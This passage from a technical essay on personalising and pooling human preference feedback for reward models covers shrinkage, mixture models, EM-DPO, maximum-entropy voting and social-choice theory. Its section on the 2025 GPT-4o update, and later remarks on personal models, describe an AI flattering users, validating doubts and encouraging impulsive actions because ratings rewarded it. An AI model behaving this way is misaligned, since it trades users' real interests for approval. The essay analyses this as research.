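|---|---|---|
| First group | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second group | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Third group | 40.3% | 73.1% |
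| All | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The pooled model did no better than guessing overall. Separate models raised accuracy by 21 percentage points and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 points to 9.6.

All three groups had 20 raters, which doesn't fit the paper's explanation that the gap comes from a majority dominating two minorities. The gap may instead come from overlap between the groups' preferences, or from chance, since a quarter of the data leaves only about 80 test comparisons per group. The paper also calls the setting noise-free, although it sets the consistency within groups at 80–85%. If raters follow their group's preference at those rates, even a perfect model would be right only about 83% of the time.

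The experiment shows that pooling feedback can make a reward model useless when groups want incompatible things. It can't show whether real users fall into distinct groups or how often their preferences conflict, because the researchers designed the raters to have distinct groups with conflicting preferences.

Raters simulated by a language model are more lifelike, but they are also a poor guide to individual differences, even when they get the average right. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each PRISM-X participant, using the person's demographic details and written preferences. The simulated rankings reproduced the average popularity of the four models almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99 when GPT-4o read the participants' own conversations. But they identified the individual's favourite in only 40.1% of trials, and this fell to 32.3% when GPT-4o held its own conversations.

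### The GPT-4o update

Feedback can also mislead when users agree. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Three days later, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it started restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The update it describes added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the ratings were probably only one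 cause.

The tests before release also relied heavily on immediate reactions. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for flattery and went ahead because of the positive results. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

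The case is good evidence that a person's immediate approval can differ from what serves them over time. This can happen with one user or with millions who have identical tastes. Training a separate model on each user's ratings would not solve it, because each model could learn to flatter its own user. In PRISM-X, the pooled and personalised models together scored 0.5 points higher on a ten-point sycophancy scale than the models without such training. Each additional point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, after adjustment for length and other traits.

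The case is much weaker evidence about pooling. Pooling would be to blame if users who enjoyed the flattery had outvoted those who disliked it, but OpenAI's accounts don't break down the feedback by user. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI did acknowledge in the earlier statement that "a single default can't capture every preference", which is a separate problem.

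## Can a model keep users apart when each gives little feedback?

Training a separate model for each user preserves the differences between users but leaves each model with very little data, while training a single model for everyone provides plenty of data but loses those differences. Most methods fall between the two, using other people's feedback to interpret the few answers each user gives.

### Starting from the population average

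Suppose a developer wants to know how often one user prefers the shorter of two replies. The average over all users is 60%, and individual rates follow a Beta(3, 2) distribution, which has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the user has picked the shorter reply k times in n answers, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is

(3 + k) / (5 + n)

The formula treats every user as if they had already given five answers, three of them for the shorter reply. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it pulls each user's estimate towards the average. For someone who always picks the longer reply, the estimated chance of picking the shorter one starts at 60% and falls to 50% after one answer, 30% after five and 12% after 20.

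The table shows the average squared error of this estimate and its two alternatives.

| Answers from the user | User's own rate | Population average | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.008 |

With five answers, the user's own rate is no more accurate than the population average, but combining them halves the error.

The right amount of shrinkage depends on how much users differ. If individual rates had a standard deviation of only 7 points, there would be about 50 invented answers, and five choices of the longer reply would lower the estimate only to 55%. The developer has to estimate this spread from people who answered more than once, because one anonymous answer per person reveals only the average.

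Shrinkage also works for reward weights. A maximum-entropy model fitted to one user's n demonstrations matches that user's average features F_i exactly. If the developer adds a penalty of (κ/2)‖θ_i − θ̄‖² for moving the user's weights θ_i away from the population's weights θ̄, the condition becomes

F_i − (average features under the model) = κ(θ_i − θ̄) / n

The right-hand side goes to zero as demonstrations accumulate, so the model gradually returns to exact matching. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (Arora, Banerjee and Doshi, 2020) describes a related method by Adam Gleave and Oliver Habryka, which assumes that the rewards for most tasks are close to the average across tasks.

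This assumption fails when users form separate groups. If half of them want 100-word replies and half want 500-word replies, the model's estimate for a new user starts at the average of 300 words, which nobody wants.

### Sorting behaviour into groups

A *mixture model* assumes that each user belongs to one of several groups with its own reward. Suppose the two groups of spreadsheet users now follow their rankings 90% of the time. Before a user answers, the probability that they belong to the smaller group, which wants an explanation, is 40%. It rises to 86% if they choose B over A, and to 98% if they do so again. Choosing B over C doesn't change the probability, because both groups prefer B to C.

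This calculation assumes that the developer already knows the groups. Usually an algorithm has to find the groups and their members at the same time. Arora and colleagues do this for demonstrations by combining maximum entropy with a *Dirichlet process*, a prior that doesn't fix the number of groups. Under this prior, a new demonstration joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new group with probability proportional to a constant α.

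Instead of sampling from the prior, Arora and colleagues turn the idea into a single optimisation. Each group's model must match the average features of the demonstrations assigned to it, and the quantity to maximise is

(sum of the groups' behaviour entropies) − (entropy of the group weights)

Each weight is a group's share of the demonstrations. The method minimises the entropy of these weights while maximising another entropy. The entropy of the weights is 0.69 for two equal groups and 0 for one, so the second term favours fewer groups.

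As written, this objective can merge users who should stay apart. In the example of the two reply lengths, a single group has a behaviour entropy of 1.10 and a weight entropy of 0, for a total of 1.10. If the users form two groups, everyone in a group writes the same reply, so the behaviour entropies are 0 and the total is −0.69. The likelihood is higher for two groups, the correct answer, since the two-group model gives each user's reply a probability of 1/2 and the pooled model gives it 1/3. Arora and colleagues search with gradient steps, which need not reach the overall maximum. Most of their runs found two groups, and a few found only one.

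They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that removed blemished onions from a conveyor belt. On a visit to a farm's processing line, they had seen workers alternate between picking up and inspecting each onion, which is slow but accurate, and rolling the onions to see more of their surface, which is faster but less accurate. The simulated demonstrator used both techniques. The table shows what the demonstrator removed from 12 blemished and 12 good onions, and what a robot removed after learning from it by each of three methods.

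| Behaviour | Inspecting | Rolling |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 4 blemished, 0 good | 8 blemished, 4 good |
| Maximum entropy | 3 blemished, 0 good | 6 blemished, 4 good |
| Bayesian clustering | 2 blemished, 0 good | 5 blemished, 5 good |
| Expectation–maximisation | 3 blemished, 1 good | 5 blemished, 4 good |

Maximum entropy did best, but only by one or two onions. It also lost less reward than the other methods when its policies replaced the demonstrator's, and 64 demonstrations were enough to make this loss very small. The robot sometimes picked up and put down the same onion repeatedly because the method had learned too low a weight for the feature that would have prevented this.

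The algorithm groups demonstrations rather than people, so it can handle a user who writes short replies on a phone and long ones at a desk. But separating one demonstrator's two distinct techniques in a simulation is much easier than separating thousands of users with overlapping tastes.

### Alternating between users and models

*Expectation–maximisation* (EM) finds groups by alternating between two steps. Chidambaram and colleagues combine it with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) in a method called EM-DPO, which trains K language models, one for each group. Let η_k be the estimated share of users in group k, and let P_k be the probability that model k assigns to a user's recorded choice. As in ordinary DPO, this probability depends on how much more likely the model makes each reply than the starting model did.

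The *E-step* estimates each user's group from all of their answers. The probability that user i belongs to group k is

γ_ik = η_k Π_j P_k(answer j of user i) / Σ_l η_l Π_j P_l(answer j of user i)

The *M-step* updates each group k by setting η_k to the average of γ_ik over all users, then retraining model k by DPO with each user i's answers weighted by γ_ik.

Suppose there are two groups with equal shares, and a user has given three answers. Model 1 assigns these answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, whose product is 0.336. Model 2 assigns them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, whose product is 0.06. The probability that the user belongs to the first group is therefore 0.336/0.396, or about 85%. In the next M-step, the user's answers have a weight of 0.85 in training model 1 and 0.15 in training model 2.

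The two steps need a starting point that distinguishes the users. If all K models start as identical copies, every user is equally likely to belong to each group, so the models receive the same training. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore begin with groups from a simpler clustering algorithm, and they acknowledge that the result is sensitive to this choice.

One test of EM-DPO used opinion polls from four countries. It simulated 1,500 users, gave each one 32 questions, and drew the answers from the distribution of poll responses in that user's country. EM-DPO did not receive the country labels. The table compares its accuracy with that of a single DPO model and of separate models trained with the true labels.

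| Country | Single model | EM-DPO | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 68.1% | 71.0% | 70.3% |
| Indonesia | 73.2% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Mexico | 75.4% | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Pakistan | 75.4% | 76.7% | 77.9% |

EM-DPO helped with two countries and hurt with the other two. Even the true labels brought little improvement, so clustering had little to gain in this test. The paper emphasises EM-DPO's larger reward margins, which measure how strongly a model favours the chosen reply. These were larger even than those of the models with true labels, which suggests that they reflect confidence more than correct predictions. EM-DPO also had an advantage that a single model can't have, because the evaluation used the test data to pick the best of its K models for each country.

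*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) extends this approach by letting the weight on each model depend on the input. A user could then get one model's style for medical questions and another's for jokes.

### A shared reward with a personal part

Grouping users ignores what the groups have in common. Both groups of spreadsheet users want a formula that works, and learning this separately for each group wastes data. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, instead write the reward for strategy i as

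R_i = R_0 + α_i × S_i

R_0 is the task reward that everyone shares, S_i is the part specific to the strategy, and α_i is the weight on S_i. Neural networks represent both parts. Training builds on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a version of the maximum-entropy method in which the reward network learns to distinguish demonstrations from the current policy's behaviour while the policy learns to imitate the demonstrations. A penalty on the size of S_i favours explaining as much as possible through R_0.

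The formula resembles Beliaev and Pedarsani's model of skill, in which each person's deviation from the shared reward counts as a mistake. In this formula, the deviation is part of what the person wants, so a shared weight of 0 on length is correct when two equal groups have opposite tastes in length.

When the groups differ in size, the shared weight depends on the penalty. If 70% of users have a weight of −1 and 30% have a weight of 1, a squared penalty gives a shared weight of −0.4, the average. A penalty on absolute size gives −1, the majority's weight. A user who has given no feedback yet would get the shared weight, even though neither value is a preference that all users share.

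Chen and colleagues trained 20 policies to balance a simulated pendulum in different ways, such as leaning it left or right. The shared reward learned from all of them had a correlation of 0.998 with the true task reward, compared with 0.51 for a single reward fitted to the pooled demonstrations. On a harder task with a hopping robot and two strategies, the correlations were 0.943 for the shared reward and 0.89 for the single reward. The strategy-specific parts of the reward were less accurate. For the pendulum, their average correlation with the true strategic preferences was 0.78, compared with 0.64 for models trained on each strategy alone.

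The researchers also asked ten people to guide a robot arm through three table-tennis strokes. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls. The method can therefore learn from human demonstrations, but the result is only weak evidence that it can learn personal taste, because the participants were told which strokes to use. The researchers also gave the algorithm the label of each stroke. With ordinary user feedback, the algorithm would first need a clustering method to supply the labels.

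### Predicting a spread of scores

When a developer has no record of who gave which answer, the model can at least show where people may disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which predicts a distribution of scores for each reply. In one version, reply a has a normal distribution with mean μ_a and standard deviation σ_a, and

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

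where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a's mean score is 1 higher than b's, people choose a 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% of the time when both are 2. The other version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores, so a reply can have one peak near the top and another near the bottom.

The spread represents hidden context, not a lack of data, so collecting more comparisons won't necessarily shrink it. To measure how much hidden context matters, the researchers calculate r², the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies' mean scores. A low r² means that much of the variation depends on something missing from the data, such as who is answering.

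They applied this to the HH-RLHF dataset, without giving the model labels to separate the helpfulness comparisons from the harmlessness ones. With normal distributions, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for both together. The corresponding values in the other version were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the two standards lowered r² in both versions, so r² did reflect the conflict. But r² was 0.53 both for the mixed data in the first version and for harmlessness alone in the second. A developer can therefore compare datasets using the same version, but can't treat any particular r² as a sign of conflict.

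The spread can also make a reward model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each reply by the lowest 1% of its distribution instead of its mean, which penalises replies that are good by one standard and terrible by another. On the jailbreak test, the version with a list of scores then preferred the harmful reply in 13.4% of pairs, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary reward model. It was slightly less accurate on helpfulness, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%. The improvement came entirely from the cautious scoring, because the same model preferred the harmful reply in 32.1% of pairs when it used the mean.

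A distribution of scores for each reply still doesn't distinguish between users. It can show that a reply divides people, but not which users like it or whether those users also like another reply. The formula also treats the scores of two replies as independent, which they aren't for the spreadsheet users. If two replies have equal mean scores, the model predicts a 50–50 split whatever their spreads, so only comparisons with other replies can reveal how divisive they are.

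### Learning from a few examples

A new user has no record, and retraining a model after each of their answers would be slow. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, which can learn a pattern from examples in its input. After training on many people's comparisons, the transformer takes a few comparisons from someone new and predicts their next choice without retraining.

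The paper proves that a simple transformer can make systematic errors with people unlike those in its training data. Each of a person's answers is coded as +1 or −1. The model multiplies each answer by the difference in features between the two replies, averages the results, and applies a fixed linear rule. Suppose the replies always differ by one unit of length. The average can't exceed 1, the value for someone who always chooses the same way, so it is 0.46 for someone with a weight of 1 and only 0.96 for someone with a weight of 4. A linear rule that is correct for the first person would estimate the second person's weight as 2.1 instead of 4.

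The theorem covers only a single-layer model with this linear rule, although the paper's introduction calls adaptation from comparisons alone "fundamentally impossible". A nonlinear rule could recover the weight of 4 from the average of 0.96.

The proposed solution is to record how long people take to choose. In a standard psychological model, evidence for one option accumulates with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold, so people with stronger preferences decide faster. The average coded answer divided by the average response time then equals twice the difference in reward. A difference of 1 gives an average answer of 0.46 and an average time of 0.23, so the ratio is 2. A difference of 4 gives 0.96 and 0.12, so the ratio is 8. Response time can therefore show how strong a person's preference is even when they almost always make the same choice.

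The researchers tested this on food choices by 42 people, treating a small group of participants as a new type of user. After four examples, the model predicted this group's choices with 58.1% accuracy without response times and 60.5% with them. After 16 examples, the figures were 63.1% and 70.5%. The task was easier than an assistant's would be, because participants had already rated every food and the model received these ratings as features. In a test on synthetic data, response times raised the simple transformer's accuracy on unfamiliar user types from 78.3% to 89.1%, but lowered it on familiar types from 93.6% to 87.8%.

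Users' response times would be much noisier with an assistant, because a user may take longer to choose when a reply is long or the phone rings.

### Choosing which questions to ask

An assistant can learn more from a few answers if it chooses the questions well. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who ask what to do about a headache. A pregnant woman should avoid ibuprofen, while a runner with a race tomorrow may want it for fast relief. Such a request can involve 20 to 30 possible preferences, but each user cares about only two to four of them.

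Their method, Pep, first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together. For a new user, it maintains a probability distribution over z, a summary of what kind of user this is. It then asks the question with the largest expected *information gain*:

H(z) − expected H(z after the answer)

With the two spreadsheet groups, the entropy over which group a new user belongs to is 0.67 before any questions. If users follow their group's ranking 90% of the time, asking the new user to compare A with B lowers the entropy to 0.32 on average. Asking the user to compare B with C leaves it at 0.67, because both groups rank B and C the same way.

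Choosing questions to minimise entropy doesn't conflict with the maximum-entropy principle, because the developer uses the principle to set probabilities from the information already available and only then chooses what to ask next. If the developer knew only that there are two groups, they would assign each a probability of 1/2, then use information gain to find the question that best separates them. The gain is an average over possible answers, so a single surprising answer can increase uncertainty. For example, if a user with a 90% chance of belonging to the larger group chooses B over A, they become equally likely to belong to either group.

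Bose and colleagues tested Pep on simulated users, with five questions per user. The table shows how well the final replies matched users' preferences. A generic reply scores 0, and a reply written with full knowledge of the user's preferences scores 100.

| Subject | Population average, no questions | Reinforcement learning | Pep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 73.2 | 71.4 | 77.4 |
| Mathematics | 74.3 | 76.2 | 80.1 |
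| Social situations | 82.1 | 71.3 | 87.3 |
| Common sense | 72.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 |

Pep clearly beat a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions, but that model did worse than asking nothing on three of the four subjects. On mathematics, it asked every user the same questions regardless of their answers. Pep's five questions added only four to six points over the population average, so most of the benefit came from knowing what users typically want.

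Choosing the questions adaptively helped less than knowing how preferences correlate. After five questions, adaptive selection closed 24% of the gap between the population average and full knowledge, and random selection closed 21%. Without the learned correlations, the score barely improved regardless of the number of questions. Real users might benefit less than simulated users, since their answers can be inconsistent and their preferences may change.

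Questions also take the user's time. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan study two groups with opposite preferences on each of n features, where each user departs from their group's preference on any feature with probability p. Answering a question is as bad for the user as one wrong guess. Suppose 60% of users belong to the larger group, p is 0.1 and there are ten features. If the assistant guesses everything, it gets 4.2 features wrong on average. Asking one question reduces this to 1.6, or 2.6 when the question itself is counted, so it is worth asking.

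If the larger group makes up 95% of users, an assistant that guesses every feature without asking gets only 1.4 of the ten wrong on average. Asking one question doesn't help, because no single answer would change its guesses. But for members of the smaller group, it gets nine of the ten features wrong. Two questions would usually identify these users, though everyone else would have to answer them too. Park and colleagues find that an assistant should ask more when the developer cares about inequality between users as well as their average benefit.

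### The number of groups and users who fit none

Every method that groups users needs a way to choose the number of groups. Chidambaram and colleagues treat the number as a setting to tune, and they note that real preferences probably vary continuously. With too few groups, a model averages over people who want different things, and with too many, each group has too little data. A Dirichlet process requires choosing α instead of the number of groups. For 1,000 users, the expected number of groups is about 7 if α is 1 and about 47 if α is 10. The best check is whether adding groups improves predictions of the same users' answers that were withheld from the algorithm.

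A user may also fit none of the groups. The probabilities in the E-step always sum to 1, so the algorithm assigns such a user to whichever group fits least badly. If a user's answers have a probability of 0.001 under the first group's model and 0.0001 under the second's, the algorithm gives the first group a probability of 91%, even though neither model describes the user. A developer can detect this by checking how probable the user's answers are under each model, and can then fall back on the population average or ask more questions.

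Methods that assume a single correct answer serve such users less well. *RE-PO* (2025) also uses expectation–maximisation, but its hidden variable is whether each label is correct. It repeatedly sets an annotator's reliability to the average probability that their labels are correct. Suppose an annotator starts with a reliability of 80%, but the model gives each of their choices a probability of only 10%. If the model doesn't change, their reliability falls to 31% after one update, 5% after two and below 1% after three. At that point, each answer counts as evidence for the opposite reply. This is useful if the annotator misread the instructions and reversed the labels, but if a user has consistent minority tastes, their answers are counted as support for the majority's preferences.

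### Privacy and flattery

Personalisation requires a record that links a user's answers, and the correlations that let a model ask fewer questions can also reveal things the user never mentioned. In the headache example, a few answers about medication safety might indicate a pregnancy. Park and colleagues suggest privacy as one reason to ask about individual preferences instead of group membership, for example when the groups reflect people's finances. But this offers limited protection, since two answers can be enough to identify a user's group with 98% confidence. Bose and colleagues recommend telling users when a reply depends on inferred preferences and letting them correct the inferences. They also warn that the learned correlations could reproduce social biases.

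None of these methods stops a personal model from learning to flatter its user. Under shrinkage, other people's feedback limits this at first, but it has less influence as the user gives more feedback. Using response times could make the problem worse, because the model would treat an instant thumbs-up for flattery as a strong preference.

A reward with a shared part and a personal part offers some protection against flattery if the developer limits the personal part to features such as length and tone, and leaves accuracy to the shared part. The assistant could then adapt its style to each user without learning which users like to be told they are right. But the shared part must be learned from feedback that rewards accuracy, and the GPT-4o update suggests that ratings pooled from many users can reward flattery too.

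## Can maximum entropy combine different preferences into one training target?

Even an assistant that adapts to each user needs a default for people who have given no feedback. That default currently comes from pooled comparisons, which combine users' preferences by the Borda count. A developer could instead deliberately apply maximum entropy to the whole population of users. In 2009, Roger Sewell, David MacKay and Iain McLean proposed an election method that does this for voters.

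### Maximum-entropy voting

The method starts from the share of voters who prefer one option to another, for every pair of options. It then finds the probability distribution over complete rankings that has the highest entropy while reproducing all these shares. For example, if 60% of voters prefer A to B, A must rank above B with probability 0.6.

*Maximum entropy methods for single-winner elections?* (MacIver, 2012) explains why at least one distribution always satisfies the maximum-entropy constraints. The *random dictator* rule picks one voter at random and adopts that voter's ranking. The chance of picking someone who prefers A to B equals the share of voters who do, so the resulting distribution satisfies every constraint.

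The argument requires the shares to come from one set of consistent rankings, which sparse feedback may not provide. In the earlier example where a different spreadsheet user judges each pair, the answers form a cycle 24% of the time. When they do, no ranking agrees with all three, so no distribution can reproduce them, and the developer has to relax the constraints.

By the usual Lagrange calculation, the solution has the form

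P(ranking) = exp(Σ λ_ij) / Z, summed over the pairs in which the ranking places i above j

Ammar and Shah (2012) use this formula to combine comparisons in *Efficient Rank Aggregation Using Partial Data*. It needs only one multiplier for each pair, or 190 for 20 replies. But Z is a sum over all rankings, and 20 replies have about 2.4 × 10^18 of them. Ammar and Shah state that computing the pairwise probabilities exactly from the multipliers is #P-hard, or at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known fast algorithm. Their approximate method repeatedly swaps two random items in a ranking and keeps or rejects the swap according to the multipliers, but the number of steps they can guarantee is sufficient grows exponentially with the length of the list. The sum is manageable for short lists like those in InstructGPT, where contractors ranked at most nine replies, which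 have 362,880 possible orders.

For the spreadsheet users, the method recovers the true preferences. Everyone prefers B to C, which leaves the rankings ABC, BAC and BCA. A must rank above B with probability 0.6, and it does so only in ABC, so ABC has a probability of 0.6. A must also rank above C with probability 0.6. This happens in both ABC and BAC, so BAC has a probability of 0. The remaining 0.4 goes to BCA. Only this distribution satisfies the constraints, so maximizing entropy doesn't affect the result.

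Maximum entropy does affect the result when two equally large groups of users rank three replies ABC and CBA. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50, so the method gives each of the six possible rankings a probability of 1/6. An assistant that drew a ranking from this distribution and sent its top reply would send B a third of the time, although no user ranks B first.

Maximum-entropy voting handles some near-duplicates better than the Borda count does. Suppose every user ranks the near-duplicate A′ just below A. The share of users who prefer A to B then equals the share who prefer A′ to B. Since A always ranks above A′, B can never come between them, and neither can C. A and A′ are therefore adjacent in every ranking, and adding A′ doesn't change the chances of B or C coming first. But if half of each camp preferred A′ to A, every pairwise share among the four replies would be 50%. The method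 would then assign equal probability to all 24 rankings, and B's chance of coming first would fall from 1/3 to 1/4.

### Different constraints give different populations

*Beyond Kemeny Medians* (2026) notes that pairwise probabilities do not in general determine a distribution over rankings. A developer could instead record how often each reply takes each position, or how often one reply comes directly after another. The table shows the results of maximum-entropy inference from each kind of record in two populations.

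| Recorded information | Users split evenly between ABC and CBA | Users split evenly among ABC, BCA and CAB |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise shares | All six rankings equally | The true split |
| Position frequencies | The true split | All six rankings equally |
| Succession frequencies | The true split | The true split |

In the first population, B is always second, so position frequencies rule out the four rankings that nobody holds. In the second, every reply takes each position a third of the time, so position frequencies don't show which rankings people hold. The pairwise shares of 2/3 do, because only the true split produces them.

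Succession frequencies do well in both cases, but they can also imply preferences that nobody has. *An autocomplete model for elections* (Duchin and Tapp, 2026) gives an example with five candidates. Half the voters name only the third candidate, and the other half rank all five in order. A model based only on how often each name follows another gives a quarter of the probability to each of four ballots, including two that nobody cast, one listing only the first three candidates and the other only the last three.

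Duchin and Tapp tested their models on Scottish local elections, mainly the 282 contests with seven candidates. Maximum entropy with succession frequencies generated ballots closer to the real ones than any of their other methods did, including when they measured closeness by candidates' positions, but they found it too slow for even moderate numbers of candidates. Their simpler methods based on succession also outperformed one based on head-to-head results. The head-to-head method did not maximise entropy, so the experiment doesn't test the 2009 proposal directly, but it suggests that head-to-head results leave out a lot about how people rank candidates.

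### From many rankings to one policy

Suppose the developer knows the spreadsheet users' rankings exactly. A training target must be a single score or distribution, and the developer can get one from the same 60–40 split in several ways.

| Rule | Resulting policy |
|---|---|
| Draw a ranking and send its top reply | A 60% of the time, B 40% |
| Take the most probable ranking and send its top reply | Always A |
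| Send the reply with the best average position | Always B |

The last rule, which ranks replies by average position, is the Borda count again. Ammar and Shah prove that a reply's average position depends only on its pairwise shares, whichever distribution over rankings produced them. A developer using this rule therefore doesn't need the difficult calculation of fitting the maximum-entropy distribution, because adding up the original shares gives the same order.

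MacIver considered maximising entropy over the candidates instead of the rankings, but he found it "not obvious what the equivalent constraints should be". Without constraints, each reply would get the same probability whatever the voters wanted.

### Averaging rewards and averaging policies

A developer who knows each user's probability of choosing each reply could average these probabilities or their logarithms. The results can be very different, as the table shows for two users with opposite favourites.

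| Reply | First user | Second user | Average of log-probabilities | Average of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.355 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.355 |

The average of log-probabilities comes from maximising mean reward plus entropy. Under Luce's rule, a user who picks reply y with probability p_i(y) has a reward of log p_i(y), up to a constant. With N users and an entropy weight of 1, the developer maximises

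Σ π(y) × (1/N) Σ_i log p_i(y) + H(π)

This is the objective from policy training with an entropy bonus, so the best policy is proportional to the exponential of the mean reward:

π(y) = (p_1(y) × … × p_N(y))^(1/N) / Z

For A, the square root of 0.70 × 0.01 is 0.084. The value is the same for C and is 0.29 for B. Dividing each value by their total, 0.457, gives the probabilities in the table.

Averaging users' probabilities directly is equivalent to picking a user at random and replying as that user would choose. Training a model to imitate pooled demonstrations has the same effect if everyone contributes equally. Averaging probabilities minimises the mean of KL(p_i ‖ π), which is large if the policy π rarely sends a reply that a user often chooses. Averaging log-probabilities minimises the mean of the reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ p_i), which is large if π often sends a reply that a user would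 almost never choose.

If the log-probabilities measure how much these users want each reply, averaging rewards serves them better. With each user's worst reply set to zero, their favourite is worth 4.25 and B is worth 3.37. The policy from averaging rewards then gives each user an average of 2.91, compared with 2.48 for the other policy. But both users may be decisive about their favourites and find B barely tolerable, in which case the calculation overstates B's value.

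Averaging rewards also gives extreme answers great influence. If the second user's probability of choosing A fell from 1% to one in a million, with the difference going to C, A's share would fall from 18% to 0.2% under the first policy, but only from 35.5% to 35% under the second. Users who understood this would have a reason to exaggerate.

Maximum entropy doesn't determine which of the two to use. The policy that maximises mean reward plus entropy has an entropy of 0.91, while the average of the users' probabilities has an entropy of 1.09. The average is closer to the maximum possible, log 3, but choosing it for that reason would mean giving up some mean reward, and entropy alone can't establish how much to give up.

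### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one collective ranking and also meet three other conditions. In *A deterministic electoral system satisfying Arrow's four conditions* (Sewell, 2025), these are that no voter is a dictator, that a unanimous preference carries over to the result, and that the collective order of two options depends only on how voters rank those two. The Borda count violated the last condition in the earlier near-duplicate example, where adding A′ moved A above B.

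Maximum-entropy voting seems to avoid the problem Arrow identified. The probability that A ranks above B equals the share of voters who prefer A to B, so it doesn't depend on their opinions of C, and a unanimous preference gets a probability of 1. No single voter decides every outcome. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, which concerns rules that return a single ranking with certainty. *Probabilistic Voting Theory* lists certainty about the winner among voting theorists' usual assumptions and explores what happens without it.

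The random dictator also reproduces these pairwise shares, so it meets the same conditions. Both methods avoid the impossibility in Arrow's theorem because they use randomness and match pairwise shares, and maximising entropy does not contribute to this.

The random dictator rule chooses a single winner by picking a random voter's favourite. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Hugo Sonnenschein showed that it is the only single-winner rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, never elects a candidate whom everyone ranks below the same rival, and never rewards lying. The computer scientist Felix Brandt considers this much more positive than Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result for rules without randomness.

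An assistant that draws a ranking from the maximum-entropy distribution and sends that ranking's top reply follows a different rule, so it must sometimes reward lying. With the two opposed camps, each reply has a one-third chance of being sent if everyone is honest. If everyone in the camp that ranks A over B over C claims to prefer C to B, only the rankings ACB and CBA fit the reported shares, and A's chance rises to one half. The lie raises expected utility from 0.43 to 0.5 for someone in that camp who values A at 1, B at 0.3 and C at 0.

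Sewell reports from experience that most voters strongly dislike the random dictator. Some distrust a draw that they can't check, and some object to giving minorities a chance of winning. He considers only the first objection reasonable. His remedy is to have each voter submit a secret number, add the numbers, and use the sum as the starting value for a program that picks the voter, so that anyone can repeat the calculation afterwards. For an assistant, the more serious problem is inconsistency, since a user who wants bare formulas would get an explanation with 40% of their requests. The advantage is that the policy changes gradually as opinion changes, whereas under majority rule a shift from 51% to 49% support for A would switch every user's reply.

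### Whose utility counts, and for how much

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for averaging utilities. Suppose that each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and so do the group's. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

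W(y) = Σ w_i u_i(y)

This rules out many ways of combining preferences, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Deciding to count everyone equally doesn't determine them either, because rescaling a person's utilities changes their influence on the sum.

Which reply wins can depend on the weights. If the larger group of spreadsheet users values A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the smaller group values them at 0, 1 and 0.5, then B has the highest sum when each user in the smaller group has more than 75% of the weight of a user in the larger group, and A has the highest sum when each has less than 75%.

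One could apply maximum entropy to the weights themselves. With no other information, it makes them equal, but someone still has to decide whether to weight users, answers or groups. Weighting users equally puts B first, with a mean of 0.7 against 0.6 for A. If each member of the larger group answers three times as many questions as each member of the smaller one, weighting answers equally gives the larger group 82% of the total weight and puts A first, by 0.82 to 0.59. Weighting the two groups equally puts B first again. This is the near-duplicate problem with people in place of replies. It matters more here because deciding how finely to divide the population partly means deciding who deserves a say.

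Harsanyi's axioms have also been disputed. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that they leave out the fairness of giving everyone a chance. Suppose two equal groups each value only their own favourite reply. Always sending one group's favourite gives the same average utility as tossing a coin between the two, so Harsanyi's formula scores the two policies equally. Many people would consider the coin toss fairer. A defender can answer that nobody does better on average under the coin toss than the lucky group does under the other policy, and that if people care about fairness, their utilities should include that concern, which the developer would then have to measure.

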